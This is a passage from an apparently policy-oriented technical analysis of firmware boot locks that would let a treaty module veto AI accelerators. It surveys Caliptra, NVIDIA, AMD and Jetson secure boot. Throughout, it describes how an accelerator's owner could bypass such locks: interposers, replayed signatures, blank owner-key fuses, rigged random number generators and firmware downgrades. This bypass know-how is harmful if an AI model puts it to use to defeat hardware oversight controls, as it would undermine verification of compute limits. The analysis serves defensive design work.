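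The main Caliptra specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, does not make that assumption and covers attackers who probe the pins of the chip package. An accelerator's owner would have more reason to try this than a laptop thief, because recording a shared firmware key once, perhaps years before leaving the treaty, would let the owner decrypt firmware for the whole fleet.

The remedy is an encrypted session. The accelerator and the module exchange public values that let both of them, but not an eavesdropper, compute the same temporary key. The module then uses the temporary key to encrypt the firmware key. The TPM standard already supports encrypted sessions, but they only protect the key if computers use them.

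Caliptra 2.1 provides commands for two such exchanges, which the control unit could use when it needs the firmware key during boot. One uses elliptic curves. The other, ML-KEM, should also withstand a quantum computer. This matters because an owner could record sessions now and decrypt them later, an attack that CHIPS Alliance specifically aims to prevent. In ML-KEM, one side sends a 1,568-byte public key and the other returns a message of the same length, which is still little data for a connection between two chips.

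An encrypted session keeps out eavesdroppers but does not prove which device is at the other end. An owner could connect an ordinary computer to the module and ask for the key. The module therefore needs proof that it is talking to a listed accelerator, and the accelerator must have a secret of its own to provide that proof. In the signing design, the accelerator could work with only the module's public key, because a signature is useless to anyone else who receives it.

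The accelerator also has to identify the module. Otherwise, an owner who had learned the firmware key could set up a session and supply the key without the module. The module can prevent this by signing its part of the exchange together with the accelerator's new public value, which then serves as the nonce. If the signature also covers the firmware's hash, it serves the same purpose as the signature in the previous design.

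Encryption then becomes a second barrier. It could help if an attacker made the boot ROM skip the signature check, because the encrypted firmware would still be useless without its key. A leak of the plain firmware would remove that protection.

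## What must be built into the chip for either scheme to work?

An accelerator's owner controls the board, the flash memory, the wiring and the power supply, so the die itself has to enforce every rule the lock depends on, whether the module signs the firmware or decrypts it. Caliptra 2.1, to which engineers from Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA contributed, shows what this involves.

Caliptra's designers put its root of trust inside the chip because a separate one is easier to bypass. An attacker can insert a small device, called an interposer, between a chip and its flash memory. The interposer could supply approved firmware while a separate security chip checks it, then different firmware when the processor boots. According to CHIPS Alliance, physical adversaries "with reasonable skill" can use an interposer to evade detection by a separate root of trust, while one inside the chip is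 much harder to defeat.

Some functions don't have to be built into the chip. Caliptra's specification lets a separate security chip deliver updates and restore damaged firmware, because an attacker with physical access can block those functions wherever they run. A boot lock can likewise leave some functions to the external module, because cutting the wires to the module only keeps the accelerator off.

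### The requirements one by one

The lock needs a boot ROM that the accelerator's owner cannot skip. If the chip could take its first instructions from flash memory, or had a repair mode that loaded unchecked code, the owner could bypass all the later checks. Makers can't leave out the repair mode, because data-center operators need to recover devices with damaged firmware. Lagar Cavilla (2022), in *Setting the Security Standard*, lists both requirements: secure boot enforcement must be immutable, and a failed check must not leave the device unrecoverable. Caliptra's subsystem mode, the fuller of its two configurations, meets both by running the same checks on normal and replacement firmware.

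CHIPS Alliance publishes a second version of Caliptra's boot ROM, called the fake ROM, for engineers who simulate a chip before manufacture. CHIPS Alliance says the fake ROM skips the firmware check by default to save time. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm which code the factory had put in the chip's ROM, not just that the chip contained Caliptra.

The chip also needs an unchangeable record of the module's public key. Otherwise the owner could generate a new key pair, replace the module's public key with the new one, and approve any firmware the vendor had signed. Caliptra's design records a party's keys as a 384-bit hash in fuses. Each fuse starts as 0 and can be permanently burned to 1. About 192 of the bits in a typical hash are 1s. To replace the module's key, the owner would need a key whose hash has 1s in all the same places. Only about one key in 2¹⁹² does, so no search would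 find one. Burning extra fuses at random would make the chip reject every key. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* includes a command that locks a group of fuses against further writing, which would prevent this too.

Storing the key is useful only if the boot code always requires a matching signature in addition to the vendor's. Otherwise, the owner could run ordinary vendor-signed firmware without the treaty's restrictions. The vendor's signature must also remain mandatory, because whoever controlled the module could otherwise load code that the vendor had never seen. Neither requirement may depend on a setting that the owner can change. In the decryption design, the boot ROM must also reject unencrypted firmware.

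The chip needs its own random number generator to make nonces. If the numbers came from a component on the board, the owner could replay an old number with the signature made for it. Caliptra can take random numbers from a generator elsewhere on the same chip, but CHIPS Alliance discourages this in finished products and rules it out in subsystem mode. Caliptra also tests its built-in generator, which fails if, for example, one of its outputs repeats the same bit 41 times in a row. These tests catch a broken generator, but they can miss one that was deliberately rigged. For example, a circuit that encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key its designer knew would pass every test, and the designer could predict every nonce.

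For the module to approve particular accelerators, each one needs an identity that its owner can neither change nor copy. Caliptra derives a permanent identity from a 512-bit secret that the factory writes into fuses. Buyers can add random values, which give the device a second identity that someone who stole the factory secret could not reproduce. The module should list accelerators by their permanent identities, because the owner can change the second one. CHIPS Alliance warns chip makers to consider whether someone on the production line could give several chips the same secret. Those chips would share a permanent identity, so a single entry on the module's list would cover all of them.

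The accelerator also needs a rollback counter that its owner cannot reset, or any old release that both parties once signed could remain usable.

None of these checks matters if the accelerator can compute without passing them. Suppose the boot ROM halts because the module's signature is missing, but the arithmetic units already have power and accept commands from the host computer. The lock has then disabled little more than a management processor. Designers could make the units depend on settings that normally come from the firmware, as NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs depend on their start-up code, but an owner who found another way to write those settings would not need the firmware. It is safer to hold the units in reset until the root of trust has approved the firmware.

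Caliptra provides a signal that its core switches on when it has approved a piece of firmware. Chip designers can connect this signal to hardware that stops a processor from running until then. But CHIPS Alliance leaves the circuits outside Caliptra to the chip's maker, so an accelerator could contain a perfect copy of Caliptra and still compute without its approval.

This is especially likely in Caliptra's simpler configuration, passive mode, in which Caliptra checks its own firmware but only records hashes of the chip's other firmware. Other boot code on the chip controls what runs. An accelerator in this mode could therefore keep running unapproved firmware while accurately reporting it.

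Accelerators that combine several dies in one package need the same protection on each die. In an arrangement that CHIPS Alliance describes, the first die fetches firmware for the others, which start from their own boot ROMs and wait to receive it. If one of them could start computing without waiting, the owner would have a partly working accelerator.

### How firmware reaches the chip

In subsystem mode, a chip can start without any flash memory of its own. A component on the board, typically the controller that manages the server, sends it the firmware at every start. CHIPS Alliance calls this streaming boot. It works as follows:

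1. The Caliptra core and the control unit start from their boot ROMs, and the core signals that it is ready for firmware.
2. The board component sends the core's firmware, up to 256 bytes at a time. The core's boot ROM checks the signatures and the version number, then starts this firmware.
3. The core receives the signed list of approved hashes, then the control unit's firmware, and checks them as in an encrypted boot.
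4. If this firmware is not encrypted, the core switches on its approval signal immediately and the control unit starts the firmware.
5. The control unit fetches the accelerator's remaining firmware and has the core check each piece before it runs.

The external module could replace the board component and use its existing connection to the chip. But delivering the firmware would not give the module any control, because the owner could swap the module for an ordinary computer that sent the same files.

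### Making the module Caliptra's "owner"

The vendor and the owner both sign Caliptra's firmware. Each signs with a conventional key and a second key meant to withstand a quantum computer. To save time, the boot ROM checks the signatures only on a short header. The header contains the hash of a table, and the table contains the hashes of the firmware files, so a change to any file still makes the check fail.

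IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) uses "owner" for whoever controls which firmware may run on a device, even if someone else bought the device and has it in their building. A treaty body could therefore make the external module the owner. Before delivery, the treaty body would have the hash of the module's public key burned into the accelerator's fuses for the owner key. The accelerator would then boot only if both the vendor and the module had signed the firmware.

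Caliptra does not require a chip to have fuses for the hash of the owner's key, and a chip that has them can leave them blank. If the stored hash is zero, the boot ROM does not compare the owner key against it. The ROM still checks an owner signature, but with whatever public key came with the firmware. The company that has the accelerator could therefore insert its own key, sign the vendor's firmware with it, and boot without the module.

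Caliptra records which owner key it used and whether the key's hash came from fuses, and includes both in its attestation. If the fuse is blank, the treaty's parties can therefore detect missing approval but cannot prevent the boot. That may be enough to deter an adversary who wants to avoid being caught, but not one willing to break the treaty openly.

The Caliptra core gets the hash from the control unit's boot ROM, which copies it from the fuses into a register in the core at each start. In the CHIPS Alliance reference design, the ROM copies the hash only if it is not zero. If a chip maker's own version left out the copying, burned fuses would have the same effect as blank ones. Inspectors would therefore have to check the control unit's boot ROM as well as the fuses.

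Caliptra's owner signature also leaves a gap because it approves a firmware release rather than each boot. Like any signature without a nonce, it can be replayed.

A chip maker could add approval at every boot without changing the Caliptra core. Before any firmware is loaded, the core's boot ROM already offers commands that generate random numbers and check signatures. The control unit's boot ROM could use them in this order:

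1. It asks the core for a nonce and sends it to the module with the device identity.
2. It has the core check the signature on the module's reply.
3. It tells the core to load firmware only if the signature is good.

Caliptra itself uses a similar exchange, with a 48-byte random number, before it opens a finished chip for debugging.

In streaming boot, the accelerator requests approval before the firmware arrives, so it cannot send the firmware's hash to the module. Instead, the module could include the hash of the permitted release in its signed reply, and the control unit could compare it with the hash of the file that arrives.

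### Could the accelerator's owner replace the module's key?

If the module's key hash is in locked fuses, no permitted procedure can replace it. This is an advantage for a treaty, but data-center companies often want keys they can change. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains that permanent keys tie a device to one owner and make it hard to resell, repair or reuse. Chips may therefore come with a way to change the owner key, and the treaty's parties would need to know who can use it.

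Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, wrote a specification for such changes for the Open Compute Project. A new device has no owner key and runs firmware that its vendor has signed. Whoever installs a key first becomes the owner, without needing the vendor's permission. A treaty body would have to install the module's key before the accelerator reached its buyer, who could otherwise install one first.

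In one version of the scheme, the device keeps the owner key only while it has power, so a separate component has to install it again after each power loss. If the component doesn't install the key, the device can still boot, because it goes back to accepting firmware that only the vendor has signed. A chip used to enforce a treaty must instead stay off until the key is installed.

Another version, called mutable locking, suits a treaty better. The device keeps the owner key when the power goes off and also stores a locking key, whose holder must approve any change. The treaty body could hold the private locking key and leave only the signing key in the module. Hillier and Zhang suggest a similar division for rented hardware, where the tenant's key approves the firmware and the device's owner holds the locking key and can take back control.

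The holder of the locking key approves the key's removal by signing a challenge from the device. The specification allows this challenge to be a fresh nonce, the device's identity or a fixed value. With a fixed value, anyone who obtained one such signature could unlock every accelerator that has the same locking key, so the treaty body should insist on nonces.

Caliptra keeps the replaceable keys in a file in external flash memory, where the accelerator's owner can reach them. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a technical document with the same title as the article on reuse, describes how the chip protects this file. The chip seals the file with a secret derived from a root key and the state of a small group of fuses. Locking or unlocking the device burns one more fuse. The device is locked when the number of burned fuses is odd and unlocked when it is even.

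For example, suppose the treaty body locks a new accelerator to the module's key, which burns the first fuse. Later unlocking the accelerator for repair raises the count to two, and locking it to a replacement module raises the count to three. The sealing secret changes each time, so the owner cannot restore the first module's file. Deleting the current file does not help either. According to CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, a locked device with a missing or damaged file starts a recovery procedure that requires either a valid backup of the same file or a signature from the vendor.

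The vendor's signature is the weak point for a treaty. It resets the device to having no owner, and whoever has the accelerator can then install a new key. Hillier and Zhang included this override so that vendors could repair devices whose owners had lost their keys. They allow, but don't require, vendors to offer an option to disable it. A treaty body would need that option, and would have to accept that losing the locking key might make an accelerator impossible to unlock.

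A chip that uses this system doesn't need the owner-key fuses, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*. Without the system, the fuses are the only standard source of the owner key's hash, and the chip maker must either have them burned or provide its own mechanism. An inspector who finds blank fuses must therefore still check whether the chip gets its owner key from somewhere else.

OpenTitan gives the manufacturer less power over ownership. Its draft protocol aims to let owners transfer chips without the manufacturer's help or interference. A locked chip accepts a new owner only after receiving a command signed by the current owner. The owner can let anyone claim the chip or name a particular successor. If the treaty body were the registered owner, the company holding the accelerator could not use the protocol to remove the module's key.

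The registered owner can also limit its own powers. OpenTitan describes four update modes, only one of which allows the unlock key to transfer the chip to someone else. The other three allow only changes by the same owner, which reduces the damage if the unlock key leaks. The owner could probably reverse this limit by signing a new configuration that allows transfers.

An accompanying page, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, describes two further protections. The manufacturer can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip but cannot unlock a locked one. It can also make chips with a fixed owner, with transfer disabled from the start. In these chips, however, the owner's keys are part of the second-stage boot code, which is stored in flash memory and signed by the manufacturer. The manufacturer could presumably sign a version with different keys, so the arrangement restricts the buyer more than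 the manufacturer.

OpenTitan's rules would suit a treaty between states that distrust the chip's maker better than they would suit a scheme with a vendor override. But these rules govern the firmware that runs on OpenTitan itself. An accelerator maker would have to build equivalent rules into the accelerator's own boot code, because a separate OpenTitan chip on the board would have the same weakness as any other outside checker.

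### What would it take to add these features?

The extra silicon should add little to the chip's cost. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than one square millimeter of a large chip, which is less than 0.125 percent of an 800-square-millimeter die. The design is also open source, so chip makers do not have to develop the cryptographic circuits or the core's boot ROM themselves.

Fitting the design into a particular accelerator is probably most of the work. The maker has to supply the fuses, protect them from tampering, write the control unit's boot ROM, connect the approval signal to the parts that do the computing, and test the result. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical protections, factory integration and security certification outside its specification. For a treaty, the maker would also have to show rival states that it had done all this correctly, which could cost more than the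 engineering.

How soon either scheme could be deployed depends on what the accelerator already contains. CHIPS Alliance (2024) released the first Caliptra specification in March 2024, but the subsystem, which includes the control unit and streaming boot, arrived only with version 2.0 in July 2025. A maker whose design lacks a suitable root of trust needs a new chip, and then has to wait for it to replace the old ones. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in flexHEG hardware is a rough guide to that wait, although a full guarantee processor is a larger addition than a boot lock.

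A chip that already uses Caliptra's subsystem mode is much closer to supporting a dual-signature lock. Someone can burn the owner-key fuses after manufacture, so an accelerator with blank fuses and the right boot code could gain the lock without new silicon. Access to the fuses would then be the main concern. CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to control who may write them in the field but leaves the method to each maker. An accelerator's owner who could write the fuses first could permanently install their own key and shut the module out.

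Approval at every boot, by contrast, needs code in the control unit's boot ROM that requests a nonce and refuses to continue without a valid reply. The maker has to finish this code before the chip goes into production.

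## How close do today's AI accelerators come?

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have much of what a boot lock needs, including a separate chip that checks the firmware before the GPU starts. But NVIDIA approves all the firmware itself, and the GPU does not seem to depend on the separate chip. Some other processors, including one of NVIDIA's smaller products, enforce a customer's key.

### NVIDIA's external root of trust

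The separate chip is a security controller made by Microchip that sits on the accelerator's board. NVIDIA calls it the CEC, after its part number, or the external root of trust. According to NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in version of the H100, the CEC authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before it lets the GPU boot. It also rejects outdated firmware, revokes signing keys, restores damaged firmware and attests to what is installed. NVIDIA (2022) also lists secure boot with the CEC for an earlier H100 card, which has eight megabits (one megabyte) of firmware memory.

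A 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum explains how the CEC works with the H100's own security hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, attributes the explanation to an NVIDIA engineer. The CEC starts first. It controls the flash memory and all updates to it, so NVIDIA also has it read and check the contents. It authenticates and loads the firmware for the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU's die. The FSP then checks the same firmware again, using code in its own boot ROM.

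The second check helps if an attacker gets past the first, but NVIDIA supplies the firmware and provisions both roots of trust, so the second check doesn't involve a second party.

The engineer's account includes the CEC only "if present", and NVIDIA has sold accelerators without it. During a shortage of the CEC1712, the chip it used at the time, NVIDIA offered six Ampere models, including the 80-gigabyte A100 card, both with and without it. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, the cards without the chip still had secure boot and rollback protection but lacked firmware attestation, key revocation and the ability to update firmware without going through the host computer. NVIDIA described the root of trust inside the GPU as the primary one and expected it to be enough for most customers. The retailer Source Code's page *NVIDIA H100 GPU Computing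 Accelerator* also lists an H100 card without the CEC.

If the same GPU works on cards with and without the CEC, it cannot require a signature from the CEC. NVIDIA may set some fuses differently on cards that have the chip, but it has not described any such setting. This therefore looks like the reset design, in which the processor cannot confirm the separate chip's decision. If an owner removed or replaced the CEC, firmware would still have to pass the FSP's check, but the owner could run any NVIDIA-signed firmware that the GPU's own rollback protection allowed.

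### From the security processor to working firmware

The CEC also has a narrower view of the firmware than a treaty module would need. It guards the flash memory on the board, but the program that manages the GPU while it works arrives later, from the host computer. NVIDIA distributes this program, called GSP-RM, with its drivers. It runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), another small processor on the die. Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation describe the boot of a Hopper GPU such as the H100. With the CEC present, it goes as follows:

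1. The CEC checks the flash memory and loads the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP's boot ROM checks this firmware again and starts it.
3. The driver on the host computer puts two files into the computer's memory. One is GSP-RM and the other is a small loader called the FMC. The driver sends the FSP a message with the FMC's location, a hash, a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies the FMC, checks its signature and starts it.
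5. The FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.

The hash is a 48-byte SHA-384 digest, and the signature uses RSA with a 3,072-bit key. Unlike Caliptra's pair of signatures, this one would not withstand an attack by a large quantum computer.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the FSP must compare it with a reference value already on the chip. The kernel documentation doesn't specify where the chip stores this value, which would be NVIDIA's key or its hash. This matters for a treaty because a second party's key would probably have to be stored in the same kind of place. If the reference value is in the FSP's replaceable firmware, NVIDIA could add another in an update, but if it is in ROM or fuses, the chip might have no room for a second.

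Ampere GPUs have no FSP, and their firmware passes through several processors. The driver takes start-up programs from the GPU's firmware image and loads them into small processors called Falcons. A boot ROM in the Falcon checks each program that needs the highest level of privilege. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes one such program, the Booter, which runs on a Falcon called SEC2 and then checks and starts GSP-RM on the GSP. Another privileged program runs on the GSP and loads the code that initializes the hardware. A module's veto would have to cover every way privileged code can start. On Hopper, the FSP gives designers a single place to put the veto.

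Blackwell, the next generation, may complicate this again. Its FSP follows the same sequence as Hopper's, with small differences. Hopper uses version 1 of the message format and Blackwell uses version 2, according to a June 2026 change to the Linux driver by NVIDIA's John Hubbard (2026). Hubbard (2025) had earlier confirmed that the signature size differs too, and the driver code in the Linux kernel's *drivers/gpu/nova-core/firmware/fsp.rs* (2026) sets the maximum key size at 3,072 bits. A larger difference is that Blackwell GPUs may also be able to start the GSP through SEC2, as Gu and colleagues' reading of the driver suggests. If so, SEC2 would also have to require the module's approval, or an owner could boot through SEC2 without it.

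### What NVIDIA's GPUs lack

The message to the FSP has fields for one public key and one signature, and both are NVIDIA's. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that secure boot allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. NVIDIA does not appear to have documented any way for a customer, regulator or treaty body to add a second signature that the GPU would require.

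NVIDIA also controls how the chips prove what they are running. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, the company gives every external root of trust certificates under its own root certificate and does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. GPU attestation is similar. To check an H100's attestation, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and gets the expected firmware hashes from another NVIDIA service.

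These certificates matter to a treaty because the module must identify the accelerators it serves. They do not determine which firmware may run, so replacing them would not give anyone a veto over firmware. Every H100 has a unique private key in its fuses, so inspectors could record each accelerator's public identity key themselves and depend less on NVIDIA. They could also examine the firmware and compile their own list of permitted hashes.

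NVIDIA is more flexible with BlueField-3, a processor for network cards. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, customers can install their own certificate chains in extra slots beside NVIDIA's. A treaty body could use such a slot to give a device its own identity, but it still would not control the device's firmware.

In other respects the H100 is fairly close to the per-boot signing design. It has an immutable boot ROM, an identity that the owner cannot change, and protection against old firmware, although that protection has important limits. It must also be able to generate unpredictable numbers, because the GSP negotiates fresh encryption keys with the driver in confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server.

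NVIDIA's external roots of trust already sign messages that contain a nonce. On the switch trays of its GB200 racks, which connect Blackwell GPUs to one another, these separate chips protect the firmware of the NVLink switches, the management controller, the main processor and a programmable logic chip. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lets the requester of an attestation supply a 256-bit nonce, which the external root of trust signs together with its measurements. An outsider can use this to learn which firmware is in the flash memory. A boot lock needs the same kind of exchange in the opposite direction, with the accelerator supplying the nonce and checking the signature before it starts. The external root of trust could probably do its part with new firmware, but the accelerator's part is missing.

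### Could NVIDIA add the check with an update?

NVIDIA might be able to supply the accelerator's half without a new chip, because the FSP is already running replaceable firmware when it checks the FMC. A new version of that firmware could generate a nonce, send it with the FMC's hash and the GPU's identity, and start the FMC only if the module has signed all three. The driver already exchanges messages with the FSP and could pass the request to the module.

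The module would also have to approve GSP-RM, which contains most of the functions that a treaty might restrict. The FMC checks only that NVIDIA has signed GSP-RM, so if the module approved the FMC alone, an owner could pair an approved FMC with a version of GSP-RM that the module had not approved. The request therefore has to include the hashes of both files, and the FMC has to refuse to run GSP-RM if its hash doesn't match the approved one.

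A lock added by such an update would be weaker than one in the boot ROM, because the ROM would still accept any FSP firmware that NVIDIA had signed, including releases from before the change, unless rollback protection excluded them. The check would also have to be permanent. The FSP can change certain settings without new firmware, such as whether the GPU runs in confidential computing mode, and it stores them in memory that survives a restart. Such a setting would be a poor way to turn the lock on or off if the owner's software could change it.

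It is also unclear how much an H100 can do if GSP-RM never starts. Gu and colleagues made about 4.2 million reads to cover the whole 16-megabyte range of addresses through which a host computer controls the GPU. In normal mode, about 333,000 locations (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential computing mode, a hardware filter hid almost everything, and only 1,042 locations did. The purpose of most of these locations is secret. The GPU had already booted, so the experiment doesn't show that an owner could run computations without the firmware, but it does suggest how much of the hardware NVIDIA would have to explain to inspectors.

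The decryption design would also build on NVIDIA's earlier use of firmware encryption. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces the company's protections through four generations. NVIDIA began authenticating firmware on the V100, encrypted it on the T4 so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, and added the external root of trust on Ampere. But a T4 starts without an external module, so the means of decrypting its firmware must already be on the card.

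### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has kept this general approach in its newer products. Nertney and Mandakolathur's account of secure boot, updated in August 2025, covers Blackwell as well as Hopper, and an NVIDIA datasheet (2025) lists "secure boot with root of trust" for a Blackwell server card. Neither document mentions approval by anyone outside NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's Rubin generation is now in production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that its racks encrypt data on the links between chips and can attest to their hardware. In NVIDIA's attestation guides, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now also covers the generation's networking parts, adding the sixth-generation NVLink switch and the ConnectX-9 network card. For these products, NVIDIA both vouches for the devices and publishes the measurements a verifier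 should expect, and it encourages customers to build their own verifiers. Another page of the guides, *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, still lists the external root of trust beside the new parts.

Outsiders are getting better ways to learn which firmware an NVIDIA system runs. That would help against a state that fears detection, but it doesn't let anyone except NVIDIA stop the firmware from running. Commercial customers have little reason to ask for a mechanism that would let someone else block firmware on their own machines.

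### Chips that enforce another party's key

NVIDIA already sells a processor that can be locked to a customer's signing key. Its Jetson Orin modules are small computers for robots and similar machines, with a GPU and a general-purpose processor on one die. As NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains, the customer creates a key pair and burns a 64-byte hash of the public key into the chip's fuses. From then on, the boot ROM accepts only boot files that the customer has signed. The customer can also burn in a 32-byte secret key that the chip uses to decrypt its bootloader. NVIDIA allows this encryption only together with signing. Once the customer burns a final fuse, the chip blocks most further changes to the fuses.

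A treaty body could take the customer's place and burn the hash of the module's key into the fuses before delivery. This would not be a full dual-signature lock, because the documented procedure requires the customer's signature but not a second one from NVIDIA. The customer's signature also has no nonce, so an owner could replay it. The decryption key doesn't help either, because it stays in the chip and no module has to supply it. The chain of trust that begins in the fuses ends at the bootloader, which checks later software against a separate set of keys that the treaty body would also have to control.

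Jetson modules are far too small to train frontier models, but they show that NVIDIA has working fuses, boot code and factory tools for another party's key. Its data-center GPUs probably lack support for such a key more because of product decisions than because NVIDIA doesn't know how to build it.

AMD's server processors come closer to a lock with two parties. AMD's Platform Secure Boot works in stages, which Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* describes:

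1. A security processor on the die starts from its boot ROM, which contains a hash of AMD's root signing key.
2. The boot ROM checks AMD's bootloader in the flash memory and loads it.
3. The bootloader checks the first block of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the rest of the computer.
4. If that check succeeds, the bootloader releases the main processor cores, which have been waiting.

The computer's maker signs the BIOS and can burn a hash of its own key into the processor's fuses. The processor will then never start with another maker's BIOS, even on a different board. Nertney mentions this restriction as a way for CPU vendors to provide assurance about their hardware.

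A processor tied in this way needs AMD's signature on the bootloader and the computer maker's signature on the BIOS, so either company can withhold approval of new firmware. The main cores stay idle until both checks succeed, as an accelerator's arithmetic units would have to under a boot lock. Companies that buy servers have accepted the arrangement even though it makes used processors harder to resell.

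However, the bootloader that checks the computer maker's signature is itself a replaceable file that AMD signs, so AMD could sign one that leaves out the check. The computer maker has no such power over AMD. For a treaty, it would be better for the boot ROM to check both signatures, as Caliptra's does.

A feature listed on the datasheet may also be switched off on the actual machine. IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) found that several major vendors had failed to configure Platform Secure Boot properly. Their mistakes presumably did them little harm, because a computer maker and its customers usually want the same thing from secure boot. The owner of a treaty-controlled accelerator, however, would have a reason to look for misconfigured chips, so inspectors would have to read the fuses of individual accelerators rather than rely on the model number.

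### Accelerators from other companies

AMD's Instinct accelerators, which compete with NVIDIA's in the data center, may not follow the same boot rules as AMD's server processors. AMD (2026) was still publishing firmware changes for the MI300X in May 2026, so the chip's firmware can be replaced after sale, and AMD presumably signs it. It has not been established whether any fuse on the chip could hold a second party's key.

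Google's TPUs are a different case because Google designs them, runs most of them in its own data centers, and owns the Titan chips that can check an accelerator's firmware. If a treaty restricted Google's use of TPUs, the lock would have to constrain the same company that signs the firmware. Google's signature would then give other parties no protection, so they would have to rely entirely on the module's signature.

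The same is true of Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia, which those companies developed for their own clouds. Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators to others, but a rival government would be unlikely to regard Huawei as independent of the Chinese state, just as China might not trust NVIDIA. The details of the boot chain and its keys remain to be established for all three product lines.

Caliptra could give several of these companies a common starting point. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it as a root of trust for future processors, GPUs, network cards and drives, according to Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*. Their support does not mean that any particular accelerator contains it. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the company's own FSP, and Google says it pairs Titan with Caliptra but does not specify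 which TPUs, if any, contain it. Even an accelerator with Caliptra would start without a second party's approval if it used passive mode or had blank owner-key fuses.

The table compares who holds the keys. None of the documented schemes requires fresh approval at every boot.

| Chip | Who approves the firmware | Can another party's key be made mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell data-center GPUs | NVIDIA | No documented way |
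| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | The customer, after burning its key hash into the fuses | Yes, for the boot files |
| AMD server processors with Platform Secure Boot | AMD for the bootloader, the computer maker for the BIOS | Yes, permanently, but AMD's bootloader enforces it |
| Any chip with Caliptra in subsystem mode | The vendor and the registered owner | Yes, if the owner's key hash is in the fuses |
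| AMD Instinct | Presumably AMD | Not established |
| Google TPU | Presumably Google | Not established |
| Amazon Trainium, Microsoft Maia, Huawei Ascend | Presumably each chip's designer | Not established |

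## Can the owner load older firmware that ignores the module?

Firmware that a vendor released before joining the scheme still has a valid signature but does not check for the module's approval. An owner who can install it can therefore start the accelerator without the module. This downgrade attack requires no special skill or flaw in the chip, and one old file works on every accelerator of the same model.

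Old firmware is no threat if the boot ROM itself requires the module's approval, because the module would not approve it. If the check for the module is instead in replaceable firmware, as it would be if NVIDIA added it to Hopper GPUs in an update, the owner may be able to load an older version that lacks the check, because the vendor cannot take back signatures it has already issued.

### How a rollback counter works

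With a rollback counter, the chip also stores the lowest version number it will accept. Suppose the counter is at 4, and version 5 is the first release that requires the module:

1. The accelerator runs version 4, which starts without the module.
2. The owner installs version 5. The boot ROM accepts it because 5 is higher than 4. Version 5 asks for the module's approval and continues when it arrives.
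3. The chip burns another fuse, which raises the counter to 5.
4. The owner puts version 4 back into the flash memory. Its signature is still good, but 4 is lower than 5, so the boot ROM refuses to run it.

Until the third step, the owner can return to version 4 at any time.

The version comparison has to happen before the old firmware runs. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes rollback protection in the company's DRIVE computers for cars. In these computers, the code that loads a piece of NVIDIA's firmware usually checks the firmware's version first, and the firmware then checks its own version. For the small Falcon processors, however, NVIDIA documents only the self-check. A self-check can't stop an old release that doesn't contain one, so a treaty would need the boot ROM to make the comparison, or firmware whose version the boot ROM has already checked.

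### Owners who never raise the counter

The counter cannot keep an owner from running version 4 if the owner never installs version 5, or installs it without letting the counter rise. Petrie proposed in 2024 that manufacturers raise the counter on new chips at the factory and ask the owners of existing chips to raise it when they first install the new firmware. If governments could not compel owners to update, they could make updating a condition of easier export approval for future purchases, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might work on a company that expects to keep buying chips, but a state preparing to leave a treaty would have little reason to care about a warranty.

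In some existing products, a counter can stay low even after an update. On NVIDIA's Jetson computers, the counter for the boot configuration does not rise until the customer has burned an opt-in fuse, according to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*. DRIVE computers have the same fuse, and only software checks it. They also postpone the increase if the voltage or temperature is unsuitable for burning fuses, and try again at the next boot. If there are two copies of the firmware, the counter rises only to the lower of their two version numbers.

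These choices make sense for a car, which has to start in many conditions. But an accelerator's owner controls the temperature, the power supply and the second copy. For a treaty, version 5 should raise the counter before it lets the accelerator compute, and halt if it can't raise it.

Once the counter has risen, the protection no longer depends on the owner's cooperation, so the parties need to raise the counter to 5 on every declared accelerator while inspectors still have access. If 9,900 accelerators in a data center of 10,000 have reached 5, the other 100 are a fairly small problem. Undeclared accelerators are a bigger problem, because their owner can keep them on version 4 indefinitely.

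### Where the chip stores the counter

Fuses on the die are the safest place for the counter because a burned fuse cannot return to its earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is the least safe because an owner could save its contents while the counter was at 4 and write them back after the counter had risen. Signing the stored data does not prevent this, as Petrie points out in discussing records of used licenses, because the old data was also correctly signed.

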